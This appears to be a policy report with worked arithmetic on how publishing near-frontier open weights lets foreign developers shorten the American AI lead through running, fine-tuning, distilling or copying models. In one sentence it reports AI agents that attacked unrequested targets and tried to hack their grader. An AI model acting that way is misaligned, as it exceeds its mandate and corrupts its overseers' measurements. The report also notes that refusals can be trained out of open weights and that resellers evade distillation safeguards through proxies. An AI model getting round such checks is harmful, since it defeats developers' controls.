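# American open-weight AI releases and the United States' lead over foreign developers

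## What open weights are and what it means to spend a national lead

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. The models behind the American chatbots ChatGPT and Claude are closed. American firms also publish open-weight models, but most of the capable ones came from Chinese developers in September 2026, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

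Some researchers, executives and policy people want the United States to stay far enough ahead of China in AI that it can slow down when safety work needs the time. An American firm that publishes the weights of a model close to the best in existence may give up part of that lead to foreign developers. People disagree about how much it gives up and whether openness brings larger gains elsewhere.

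### What the weights are

A large language model is a neural network, essentially a long series of multiplications and additions that takes a piece of text and predicts what comes next. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers the network multiplies by. They start out random. During training, software compares the network's predictions with real text, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training reward useful answers or working code. Everything the trained model can do, from translating French to finding a flaw in a browser, depends on the resulting values of the weights.

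Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months and produces a file that costs almost nothing to copy. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive. Running the largest models still takes specialised hardware, though Hedlin notes that some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device.

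People often call these models "open source", but that term implies more access than weights alone provide. Open-source software comes with human-readable code, so a programmer can see how the program works, change it and rebuild it. Someone who has only a model's weights can run the model and train it further on new examples, but cannot see what data the developer used or repeat the training from scratch. The 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *China's AI runs on American chips*, for example, describes most Chinese AI companies as "open sourcing" their best models, though what they release is a model that anyone can download and build on. A foreign developer can use such a model's abilities without the training data and code, but not having them makes it harder to learn how to train a stronger successor.

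### What publication changes

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control access to the model. The company behind a closed model can refuse customers, screen their requests and hide parts of the model's output. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic and OpenAI now conceal their models' full reasoning and run classifiers that flag attempts at distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these steps have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Resellers in China still sell access to Claude through overseas proxies, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards. An open-weight developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can often train the refusals away.

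The developer also cannot see what people do with the model when they run it on their own machines. Every request to a closed model passes through its operator's servers, which is how Anthropic could report in February 2026 that it had traced some 16 million exchanges to Chinese distillation campaigns, about 13 million of them to one company, MiniMax.

The developer also cannot take the model back. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this as one reason open weights can carry more risk than closed models. Hedlin calls it the lack of a "kill switch". For a strategy that counts months of advantage, this is the most important property of open weights. If a firm or the government decides a month after a release that it gave away too much, it cannot recover the copies abroad. A firm with a closed model can shut down the service the same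 day, although it cannot undo what customers have already learned from the outputs.

Users value the same properties that worry strategists. Businesses and researchers can adapt an open-weight model to a special task and keep confidential data on computers they control, often at a lower price. Amodei, whose company sells closed models, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on them. He was responding to a dispute about whether Washington should stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, whereas the question about the American lead concerns what foreign developers can do with American weights.

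### The frontier and the national lead

The frontier means the most capable models in existence at a given time, including those a company has finished but not released. A national lead is the number of months by which the best foreign model trails the best American one. If an American firm builds a model in January and no foreign firm builds one as capable until July, the lead is six months. In practice, the comparison is with China. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at about six and a half months, and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, puts it at six to nine.

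These figures are rougher than they look, partly because analysts can date only what is public. Epoch AI, a research group whose estimates many others rely on, dates each model by its public release. American firms often keep their strongest models internal for months, while Chinese labs seem to rush theirs out, so release dates probably understate the American lead. To correct for this, ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's average of seven, and presents the addition as a personal estimate.

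The answer also depends on which ability is meant. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) lists a dozen areas in which a country might lead, including cyber offence, robotics, autonomous weapons and the use of AI in institutions, and points out that different countries could lead in different ones. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories. He argues that the lead that counts is a difference in what one side can do to the other, such as having an attack system that the other side can neither detect nor counter. A higher place on a leaderboard might not make such a difference.

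The amount of progress AI makes in a month also varies. When AI improves twice as fast, a six-month lead represents twice as much progress. The same lead in months can therefore be a modest advantage one year and a very large one the next, and a leader who gives up a month loses more when progress is faster.

### Why a lead might buy safety

Spending a lead means giving up some months of it, by slowing down or withholding models, so that safety work can catch up. If a country is *L* months ahead and pauses for *d* months while its rival continues as before, its lead shrinks to *L* − *d* months. It still leads as long as *d* is smaller than *L*.

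Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and set off an "intelligence explosion", in which they would quickly go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Safety might then require a delay of, say, six months in the middle of the explosion, or moving a large fraction of computing power from making models stronger to alignment, the work of making sure that people can trust and control them. Only a country with a big enough lead could do either, and he wrote of the ability to "cash in" parts of the lead. A six-month delay would cut a two-year lead to eighteen months but turn a two-month lead into a four-month deficit, and he thought the United States would almost certainly not stop at all if its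 lead were that small.

Aschenbrenner also argued against relying on a treaty. If a few months' lead in superintelligence could decide the balance of power, each side would be too tempted to break an agreement and too afraid that the other would. He wanted the United States to establish its lead first. Once rivals could see that they would not win, it would offer them non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology.

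Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, sets out two scenarios for 2028. Anthropic judges American models to be "at least several months" ahead and thinks policy could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the favourable scenario, Chinese developers do not match what American firms release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies get "breathing room" to set the rules. In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind.

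Aschenbrenner thought a lead would help safety by allowing a deliberate pause at a critical moment. Anthropic argues that when rivals are close, companies feel pushed to release models before they have tested them prudently, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A longer lead would ease that pressure even without a pause. This claim seems more modest and easier to believe, though Anthropic offers it as reasoning, not as a finding. To lengthen the lead, Anthropic recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and support for exports of American AI. None of these recommendations deals with American firms that publish their own weights.

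Most of the lead Anthropic wants does not exist yet. Epoch puts the average lead at seven months, so a six-month delay of the kind Aschenbrenner had in mind would leave one month, which is within the measurement error.

The subtraction also assumes that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk disputes this, arguing that Chinese labs benefit from following American ones: they distil American models, copy efficiency gains that American labs have already proven, and buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy, so a pause would shorten the lead by fewer months than the subtraction suggests.

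Using a lead to slow down is also politically difficult. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, which implies that somebody knows how large their lead is. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. She concluded from the policies on offer that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". A lead doesn't improve safety if nobody is willing to use it to slow down. One way to enlarge the lead, she notes, is to advance American AI faster, including by letting AI systems improve AI, which is the process Aschenbrenner wanted time to make safe.

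Bauschard adds that a very large American lead might make Beijing think its time to act was running out, and give it a reason to move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the lead became harder to reverse. Aschenbrenner conceded a similar point in a note to his own essay, where he expected a strong incentive to disable a rival's computing clusters before the rival's lead became permanent. So a longer lead leaves more room for caution but may also make an early attack more tempting. Neither writer has evidence on which effect would be larger.

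### Withholding a finished model and slowing the next one

A firm can hold back in two ways, which use up a lead very differently. The first is withholding, in which the firm finishes a model but keeps it from general use. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. It gave the model only to selected partners, so they could repair their software before others had a comparable tool. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers, with access to the model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The firm keeps building in the meantime, so the American frontier keeps advancing. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it, since Chinese labs have fewer fresh outputs to learn from. The firm loses revenue, however, and customers have to wait.

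Slowing means the next model arrives later than it could have. A government or a group of firms might cap computing power or restrict the use of AI to automate AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower improvement without a halt to training. Slowing spends the lead directly, because rivals keep working. ChinaTalk expects it to use up a good part of the American advantage but probably not all of it, because each step up in ability takes a multiple of the computing power of the step before. A firm that gives up a large share of its chips therefore loses proportionally less ground. Slowing also addresses the damage a model can do before release, which withholding does not. Amodei's example is a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them.

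A single American firm can weaken both kinds of restraint by publishing weights near the frontier. If several American companies have models of similar strength, all but one might hold theirs back while they test them and help defenders patch software. The remaining company posts its weights because it wants customers and outside developers to build on its model. Anyone can then run a model nearly as good as the ones being withheld, so the other companies' delay protects only whatever edge they still have. Foreign developers can build on the published model as well. The national lead does not change that day, since it counts only foreign-built models, but the effective lead, which also counts models that foreign developers have downloaded, gets shorter. The other American firms then have fewer months to spend on slowing the next generation. The company that published may have no objection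 to their caution and no wish to help a foreign rival. Aschenbrenner noted a mild early case in 2024, when the Chinese model Yi-34B appeared to use essentially the architecture of Meta's openly released Llama 2, with a few lines of code changed. Yi's developer borrowed the design, but a developer that starts from the weights also gets the results of the training.

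## How a domestic release shortens the lead, with worked numbers

How much a release shortens the effective lead depends on how far behind foreign developers would be without it, how far the published model trails the frontier, and how quickly foreign developers can put it to use. The formula and worked cases below are this report's own. They use round numbers to show how these quantities interact and are not forecasts.

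### The formula

Let *G* be the foreign developers' own lag, which equals the national lead. Let *D* be the release lag, the number of months by which the American open-weight model trails the best closed model at publication. Let *A* be the absorption time, the number of months foreign developers need to put the weights to use.

Suppose an American firm publishes a model on 1 January that is as good as the best closed model of four months earlier, so *D* is 4. Foreign developers need a month to get it working, so *A* is 1. By 1 February the American frontier has moved on by another month, and the downloaded model trails it by five months. Foreign developers whose own best model trails by 12 months will switch to the download, and the effective lead drops from 12 months to five. Developers who trail by only four months already have something better and can ignore it. Since they will use whichever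 model is ahead:

effective lead just after absorption = min(*G*, *D* + *A*)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. The release has cost:

loss = max(0, *G* − *D* − *A*)

"Max" means the larger, so the loss is zero whenever the subtraction gives a negative number. *G* − *D* is how many months ahead of the best foreign model the American open-weight model is on the day of publication. A release therefore shortens the lead only if that margin is longer than the absorption time.

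*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses the same kind of minimum in a mathematical model of release decisions. In the model, an actor gains a capability on the day it can use the published weights effectively or the day it obtains an adequate substitute, whichever is earlier. The substitute can come from its own development, theft, distillation, a reseller or another country's release. If a state already has a substitute, withholding the American model does not remove that capability and may leave domestic defenders with fewer tools.

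Nobody knows *G* exactly, and the uncertainty raises the expected loss. If *G* is equally likely to be two months or eight, the loss is three months in the first case and zero in the second, so the expected loss is a month and a half. Putting the average *G* of five months into the formula would give no loss. Commey treats the date of the substitute as random. At the rate he uses for illustration, a sophisticated adversary takes a little over a year on average to find a substitute and has a 39 percent chance of still lacking one after a year.

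### How a release ages

The downloaded model stays the same while the frontier advances, so its lag grows by one month each month until American firms publish a better one. If they publish a new model every *C* months, always *D* months behind the frontier, the lag of the best downloaded model varies between *D* + *A* and *D* + *A* + *C*.

With a release every six months, the model released on 1 January is five months behind the frontier on 1 February and 11 months behind on 1 August. Foreign developers then finish absorbing its successor, and the lag drops back to five months. The table applies this cycle to three values of *G*, with *D* = 4, *A* = 1 and *C* = 6.

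| Foreign developers' own lag, *G* | Effective lead just after absorption | Effective lead just before the next model is ready | Loss over the cycle | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 4 | none | 0 |
| 12 months | 5 | 11 | 7, falling to 1 | 4 |
| 18 months | 5 | 11 | 13, falling to 7 | 10 |

At *G* = 4, foreign models are already closer to the frontier than the American release is, so the release doesn't shorten the lead. At *G* = 12, it shortens the lead by more than half at first, but by almost nothing six months later. At *G* = 18, it shortens the lead by at least seven months at every point in the cycle. At the present average of about seven months, it would shorten the lead by two months just after foreign developers absorb it, and would have no effect two months later.

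The result depends heavily on *D*. The four-month figure is Epoch AI's average for how far the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones since January 2026. That average covers models from every country, and since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, an American release probably trails by more. In the past, at least one did. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML benchmark, found that Meta's Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match OpenAI's GPT-4. With *D* above 12, that release would not have shortened even a 12-month lead.

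### A wider lead has more to lose

The last two rows of the table have the same effective lead. Extending *G* from 12 months to 18 lengthens the national lead but not the effective lead, because foreign developers can use the same American model in both cases. With regular releases, the effective lead is at most *D* + *A* + *C*, which is 11 months here. Whenever *G* is above that maximum, the effective lead averages *D* + *A* + *C*/2, or eight months.

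Domestic releases therefore shorten the lead most when chip controls and other measures have widened it. Suppose such measures raise *G* from seven months to 18, which is within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks policy could secure. If no American firm published strong weights, the effective lead would grow by the full 11 months. With a release every six months, the average effective lead would grow only from 6.7 months to eight. The country would have accepted the burdens of tighter controls, but foreign developers could use models almost as close to the frontier as before. They would still be much worse at building such models themselves, so if the releases stopped, the effective lead would grow by a month each month and reach 18 months about 13 months after they had absorbed the last release.

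So how much a release shortens the lead depends on whether a lead that long is achievable. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts it, arguing that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls. The gap might have shrunk faster without the controls, but an American release with *D* = 4 would not shorten a lead of two or three months. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects the gap to stay about the same size, with China three to six months behind despite having about a fifth of the computing power, because American chips are spread over many companies and what counts is how much computing power goes into a single project. With a gap of that size, a release would shorten the lead by at most a month.

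Someone who thinks chip controls will give the United States a lead of a year or more should therefore worry about domestic releases near the frontier. The effect on the lead is little reason to worry for someone who thinks China will stay a few months behind whatever Washington does.

### Level and rate

A foreign developer that downloads an open-weight model gains that model's capabilities. The download increases how fast the developer builds better models of its own only if the downloaded model speeds up the developer's research.

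The difference shows up when the United States uses its lead to pause development. Suppose *G* = 12 and the pause starts as soon as foreign developers have absorbed a release. The frontier model and the downloaded model both stop improving, five months apart, while foreign developers' own models keep improving by a month's progress every month. Those models match the downloaded model after seven months and the frontier after 12. The release gives foreign developers a better model to use for the first seven months of the pause, but their own models would also have taken 12 months to reach the frontier without it, so the pause can last just as long before a foreign model passes the frontier.

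If a developer could continue training the downloaded model as easily as one of its own, it would reach the frontier after five months. How easily it could continue the training depends largely on its computing power and on how much the lack of the original training data and code hinders it.

A downloaded model can also write research code, run experiments and check results. Let *s* be the speed-up factor, the rival's pace of research with the download divided by its pace with the tools it already had. Assume that without the download the rival keeps up with the frontier, so that *G* stays constant. With *s* = 1.25 it makes a month and a quarter of progress for every month the frontier makes, and its own lag of 12 months falls to 11.75 after one month, 11.5 after two and 11 after four. In general the lag after *t* months is:

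*G* − (*s* − 1)*t*

This holds only while the download is better than the rival's own model, so the gain shrinks as the rival catches up. With the release cycle above, the download helps a rival 11 months behind throughout the cycle, a rival eight months behind for only half of it, and a rival five months behind not at all. If the 25 percent speed-up applies only while the download is ahead, the lag takes four months to fall from 12 months to 11, and a little over two more years to fall to seven. In the pause example, the rival reaches the frontier after 10.6 months instead of 12.

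Nobody has measured *s* for downloaded American weights, and 1.25 is only an illustration. Anthropic says that Chinese labs already use American closed models to speed up their own AI research, so *s* should include only the additional speedup from downloaded weights. If American companies cut off Chinese labs' hosted access, open weights become more valuable to those labs. American researchers also have AI tools, usually newer ones, so if AI speeds up everyone's research, the frontier advances faster too. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but thinks it is less clear how much that would accelerate AI capabilities.

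### A follower that also learns from the leader

The formula above leaves out ChinaTalk's point that a follower slows down when the leader gives it less to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics paper on agreements to pause AI, separates two sources of progress for a country that is behind. Its own research adds a certain amount each month. Diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast when the gap is wide and fades as it narrows. If *g* is the gap in capability, *a* the speed of the follower's own research and *δ* the share that diffusion closes, then a leader that halts sees the gap shrink by *a* + *δg* a month. The follower catches up after

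ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *u* = *δg*/*a*

and ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio *u* compares how much diffusion and own research contribute at the moment of the halt.

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start, then fades. Gan takes the lag and the catch-up time from an AI Futures Project scenario and fits the diffusion rate to them, so Gan is assuming that a halted leader stays ahead for twice as long as its original lead.

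Gan's formula has no separate term for published weights, but it can give a rough estimate of their effect. If downloading the weights immediately closed half of the capability gap, and the follower could build on them, the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about eight. If the download instead made the follower's own research 25 percent faster and closed none of the gap, the catch-up time would fall to about 10.7 months. In this example, closing half of the gap shortens the catch-up time more than moderately speeding up the follower's own research, because that research contributes so little to begin with.

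That depends on the follower being short of computing power. Gan also considers a follower that has as much computing power as the leader, is six months behind and relies entirely on its own research. It catches up with a halted leader in 4.4 months. Anything that speeds up such a rival's research takes effect immediately. So in this arithmetic, chip controls lengthen *G*, which means a domestic release can shorten it by more, and they limit how much a rival can gain from faster research.

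### Where counting in months goes wrong

The formula treats all months alike, which would be badly wrong if AI progress accelerated. Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's scenario, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months at full speed, and the second half of the scale takes just the last three months. Gan's equations imply that the first five months cover about 8 percent of the scale and the last five cover about 65 percent.

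With such acceleration, counting only months would overstate how much a release damages the lead. When the frontier reaches 1, a rival 12 months behind on its own would be at about 0.10, and a downloaded model five months behind would be at about 0.35. The release removes seven of the 12 months but only about 28 percent of the gap in capability, because most of the progress came in the last five months. Still, the rival now has a much stronger model than it could have built, and that may be what matters if the concern is a particular dangerous ability.

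A lag measured in months can also obscure a sudden jump at the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) computes the release lag in the usual way, by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one and counting the months between their releases. On the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in June 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag was correct, but it did not reflect the nine-point gap between GLM-5.2 and the best closed model.

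A model that matches another on benchmarks may still be less useful. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests might exaggerate the gap somewhat, because testers often use outside hosting companies that may serve a degraded version of the open model. If only *D* needs correcting, from four months to eight, the loss at *G* = 12 falls from seven months to three. But most of the best Chinese models are also open-weight, so *G* probably needs the same correction. If *G* goes from seven months to 14 while *D* goes from four to eight, the loss rises from two months to five. An error that adds the same number of months to both lags, such as ignoring strong models that American firms keep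 internal, leaves the loss unchanged.

Benchmark scores can also overstate how useful a model is. Cloutier, Kan and two colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1, the Chinese model that caused a stir in January 2025, for economically valuable work. They think that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from 2026, can do many of the tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow, including coding and agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its own. A rival would therefore gain less from downloading a model like R1 than its benchmark scores suggest, but could put a model like Kimi K3 to practical use.

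The lead also differs by domain. Open-weight models lag by about four months overall, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for understanding photographs of furniture assembly. Commey notes that even within cyber, a model may be able to replace another for finding vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion. *G* and *D* therefore need separate values for each ability. Suppose foreign developers trail by six months in both mathematics and cyber offence, and an American firm publishes a model that trails the frontier by eight months in mathematics but only two in cyber offence. With an absorption time of one month, the release shortens the lead by three months in cyber offence and leaves it unchanged in mathematics. An index that averaged the two domains would give a *D* of five months and show no loss.

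## What a foreign developer gains from downloading American weights

Under the formula min(*G*, *D* + *A*), a foreign developer that has absorbed an American model has all of the model's capabilities, but its actual gain depends on how it uses the model. It can run the model unchanged, adapt it to a specialized task, train smaller models on its outputs, copy its design, or use it to speed up AI research. The download provides the model's weights and design, but the developer still needs its own chips, data and engineers.

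### Running the model unchanged

A developer needs little besides hardware to run a published model. On 15 October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model for coding and agentic tasks. It has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and it can run on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Few weights are active because the model is a mixture of experts, meaning that it contains many sub-networks (experts) and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Muse Spark Open uses 8 of 256 experts in each layer that has them, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). The computer still has to store all 256, because the next token may need a different eight.

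A developer therefore needs at least enough memory to hold the weights. Rounding each weight to fewer digits, called quantisation, shrinks a model but makes it somewhat less accurate, though the loss can be small. The Chinese start-up 01.AI reported in its paper *Yi* (2024) that its chat model with 34 billion weights, rounded to half a byte per weight, fitted on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and performed almost as well as before. The table gives the memory that several models need for their weights alone, and the number of 80 GB chips, such as Nvidia's H100, needed to hold them.

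| Model | Weights | Memory at two bytes per weight | Chips | Memory at half a byte per weight | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (Meta) | 13 billion | 26 GB | 1 | 6.5 GB | 1 |
| Yi-34B (01.AI) | 34 billion | 68 GB | 1 | 17 GB | 1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B (DeepSeek) | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 35 GB | 1 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 17 | 336 GB | 5 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 816 billion | 1,632 GB | 21 | 408 GB | 6 |

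Any sizeable company or army can find 21 chips, but serving many users is harder. To generate each token, a computer has to read the model's active weights from memory. For Muse Spark Open, these take up 21 GB at half a byte per weight, so a desktop that reads 800 GB a second could generate at most 38 tokens a second, enough for one programmer.

Data-centre chips can work on many requests at once. If we assume that a group of 16 chips writes 10,000 tokens a second in total and that an AI agent running continuously uses 50 tokens a second, the group can support 200 agents. A thousand agents would then need 80 chips, 100,000 would need 8,000, and a million would need 80,000. Agents that keep very long documents in memory would need more chips.

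Chip controls therefore restrict some uses much more than others. In an interview with ChinaTalk soon after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei said that the controls were not designed to stop a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, but that they could stop it from getting a million. Citing unconfirmed SemiAnalysis estimates, he said DeepSeek had about 50,000. Amodei was arguing for tighter controls, which makes his admission that they would not stop purchases of that size somewhat more credible. He also said that the controls then still allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, which he considered unsuitable for training but good for running finished models. A country with only H20s would have struggled to train a frontier model but could have run a downloaded one.

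On these numbers, tens of thousands of chips are plenty for a research laboratory, an intelligence unit or a team of hackers, but too few to run agents across an economy. Chips running a downloaded model are also unavailable for training the next one.

### Fine-tuning it for a special job

The best-documented military case is ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, that six Chinese researchers had described the tool in a June 2024 paper. The researchers built it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 13B (training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples) with 100,000 records of military dialogue. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and answer questions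 for people making operational decisions, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

The work needed very little computing power. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. If each of the 100,000 records was 1,000 tokens long, one pass through them took 6 × 13 billion weights × 100 million tokens, or 7.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. A single chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second could do that in about five and a half hours. Training Yi-34B from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens, as 01.AI did, would take the same chip about 50 years.

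Memory need not be an obstacle either. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight and stores several extra numbers for each one during training. A popular method called LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If a layer's weights form a table *W* with *d* rows and *d* columns, LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *UV*, where *U* has only *r* columns and *V* only *r* rows. The developer then trains 2*dr* numbers instead of *d*², or 160,000 instead of 25 million when *d* = 5,000 and *r* = 16.

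It is unclear how well ChatBIT worked. The researchers claimed that it beat some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put the tool into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that they had achieved much, calling 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that go into most models.

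Her comparison mixes two stages of training. The trillions of tokens go into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns language and general knowledge, and Meta had already done this stage for Llama 2. For fine-tuning, 100,000 examples is not a small number. 01.AI fine-tuned Yi's chat models on fewer than 10,000 hand-checked examples and found in preliminary tests that a small set like this worked better than open collections of several hundred thousand.

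The better reason to discount ChatBIT is that it was built on a weak model, Llama 2 13B. Meta had moved on to Llama 3.2 by the time Reuters ran its story in November 2024, as GZERO Media notes. The researchers also had a Chinese alternative in Yi-34B, which was public by November 2023, seven months before their paper, and which 01.AI reports matched GPT-3.5 on most standard tests. ChatBIT is good evidence that military researchers will use American weights when they are convenient, but it does little to show that those weights gave them something they lacked.

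The case also gives limited evidence of how quickly foreign researchers can make use of American weights. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and the paper appeared 11 months later, so the researchers needed at most 11 months, including the time to write up and publish the work.

Pomfret and Pang found two more papers. In one, two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, which the US government has designated as linked to the PLA, used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. The other described "intelligence policing", in which Llama processed large amounts of data to help police make decisions. Outsiders know about these projects because the researchers published them. If a military unit fine-tuned a model on its own network and published nothing, outsiders would not know, so the known cases are a minimum.

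### Training other models on its outputs

Developers can also distil a downloaded model, which means training a smaller model on its outputs. No operator can stop them, so they can generate as many answers as their chips allow, including all the reasoning. They can also see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token at each step, and train the smaller model on all of these probabilities. If the larger model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" 90 percent, "Lyon" 5 percent and "banana" almost nothing, the smaller one learns that "Lyon" is a better wrong answer than "banana".

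Anthropic traced 16 million exchanges to Chinese distillation campaigns. If each contained 1,000 tokens of output, the 16-chip group assumed above could generate as much text in under 19 days. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open lets developers distil smaller models, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*.

The developer still needs good questions, a way to discard bad answers, and a smaller model to train. That model usually ends up weaker than the one it learned from, so the gain is largest where the American model is clearly better than anything the developer already has.

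DeepSeek's best-known use of American weights came in January 2025, when it released R1 along with smaller models that it had made by training existing open-weight models on R1's outputs. It built some on Llama, including one with 70 billion weights, and others on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Llama provided general language ability at a convenient size, and R1, a Chinese model that DeepSeek had built on its own V3, provided the reasoning ability.

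DeepSeek probably saved the cost of pretraining a 70-billion-weight model, but R1 itself did not depend on the Llama variants, and DeepSeek could have used Qwen instead. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 open language models, users had downloaded the 70-billion-weight Llama variant 4.6 million times and a 32-billion-weight Qwen variant 24.7 million times by 23 May 2026. Part of that difference must come from size, since the Qwen variant runs on cheaper hardware.

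### Copying its design

Running a model requires knowing how its layers fit together, so a developer that publishes weights also publishes the model's architecture. 01.AI became the standard example of a foreign developer reusing an American architecture in November 2023. A developer on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, pointed out that 01.AI's Yi had exactly the same structure as Meta's Llama except for the names of two tensors, the blocks of numbers that hold the weights. 01.AI replied that it had renamed them for its experiments and forgotten to change them back before release (TechNode, 2023). In February 2024 the New York Times wrote that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology and trained its system with new data.

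EleutherAI, a research group that also publishes open models, argued that the newspaper had misread the complaint. The developer had asked 01.AI to change the names so that software written for Llama would also work with Yi. Meta hadn't invented the architecture. Researchers at Google had introduced its activation function, which sets how strongly each signal passes through a layer, and a Chinese company, Zhuiyi Technology, had introduced its method of tracking word order. 01.AI could have read about both in public papers.

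EleutherAI's argument is stronger. 01.AI pretrained Yi from scratch rather than starting from Meta's weights. Meta did not release its training data or training code, and said little more about the data than that they came from public sources. 01.AI therefore had to collect and filter 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text and build its own training system. It did base its model code on Meta's implementation, as *Yi* acknowledges, which saved some engineering work and made Yi compatible with popular tools, but this gain was small compared with the work of training the model.

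A detailed account of how a firm trained its model could help a competitor more than the weights, because the competitor could use it for every later model. Firms now publish less about training. The share of popular models whose developers disclosed their training data fell from nearly 80 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025, according to a study summarised in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. An American firm could therefore release strong weights while revealing little about how to build a stronger model.

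### Using it as a research assistant

How much a downloaded model speeds up research depends on how much of the work it can help with. Suppose a fraction *f* of research time goes on such work, and the model makes that work *k* times faster than the tools the researchers already had. The speed-up factor is then:

*s* = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

With *f* = 0.4 and *k* = 2, *s* is 1.25, as in the earlier example of a rival that does research 25 percent faster. A laboratory short of chips may spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish, which would make *f* smaller. If *f* is only 0.2, doubling the speed of the remaining work gives an *s* of 1.11, and an assistant that did that work instantly would raise *s* only to 1.25.

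For Chinese laboratories in late 2026, *k* may be close to 1. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* reports that three Chinese models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8, scored higher than Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on coding tasks they carry out by typing commands. Arab48, which relays Meta's own test results, reports that Kimi K3 scored 85 and Muse Spark Open 76.4 on a coding test, but puts Meta's model ahead on a test of choosing and using tools. A Chinese laboratory might therefore want Muse Spark Open for agents that work with many other programs, but would have less reason to use it for writing code.

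When Meta released Muse Spark Open, its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, expected developers in China to use the model and saw adoption abroad as a good thing, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. If the test scores are a fair guide, the model added little to the coding ability Chinese developers already had.

### Access to a capability and the ability to build the next one

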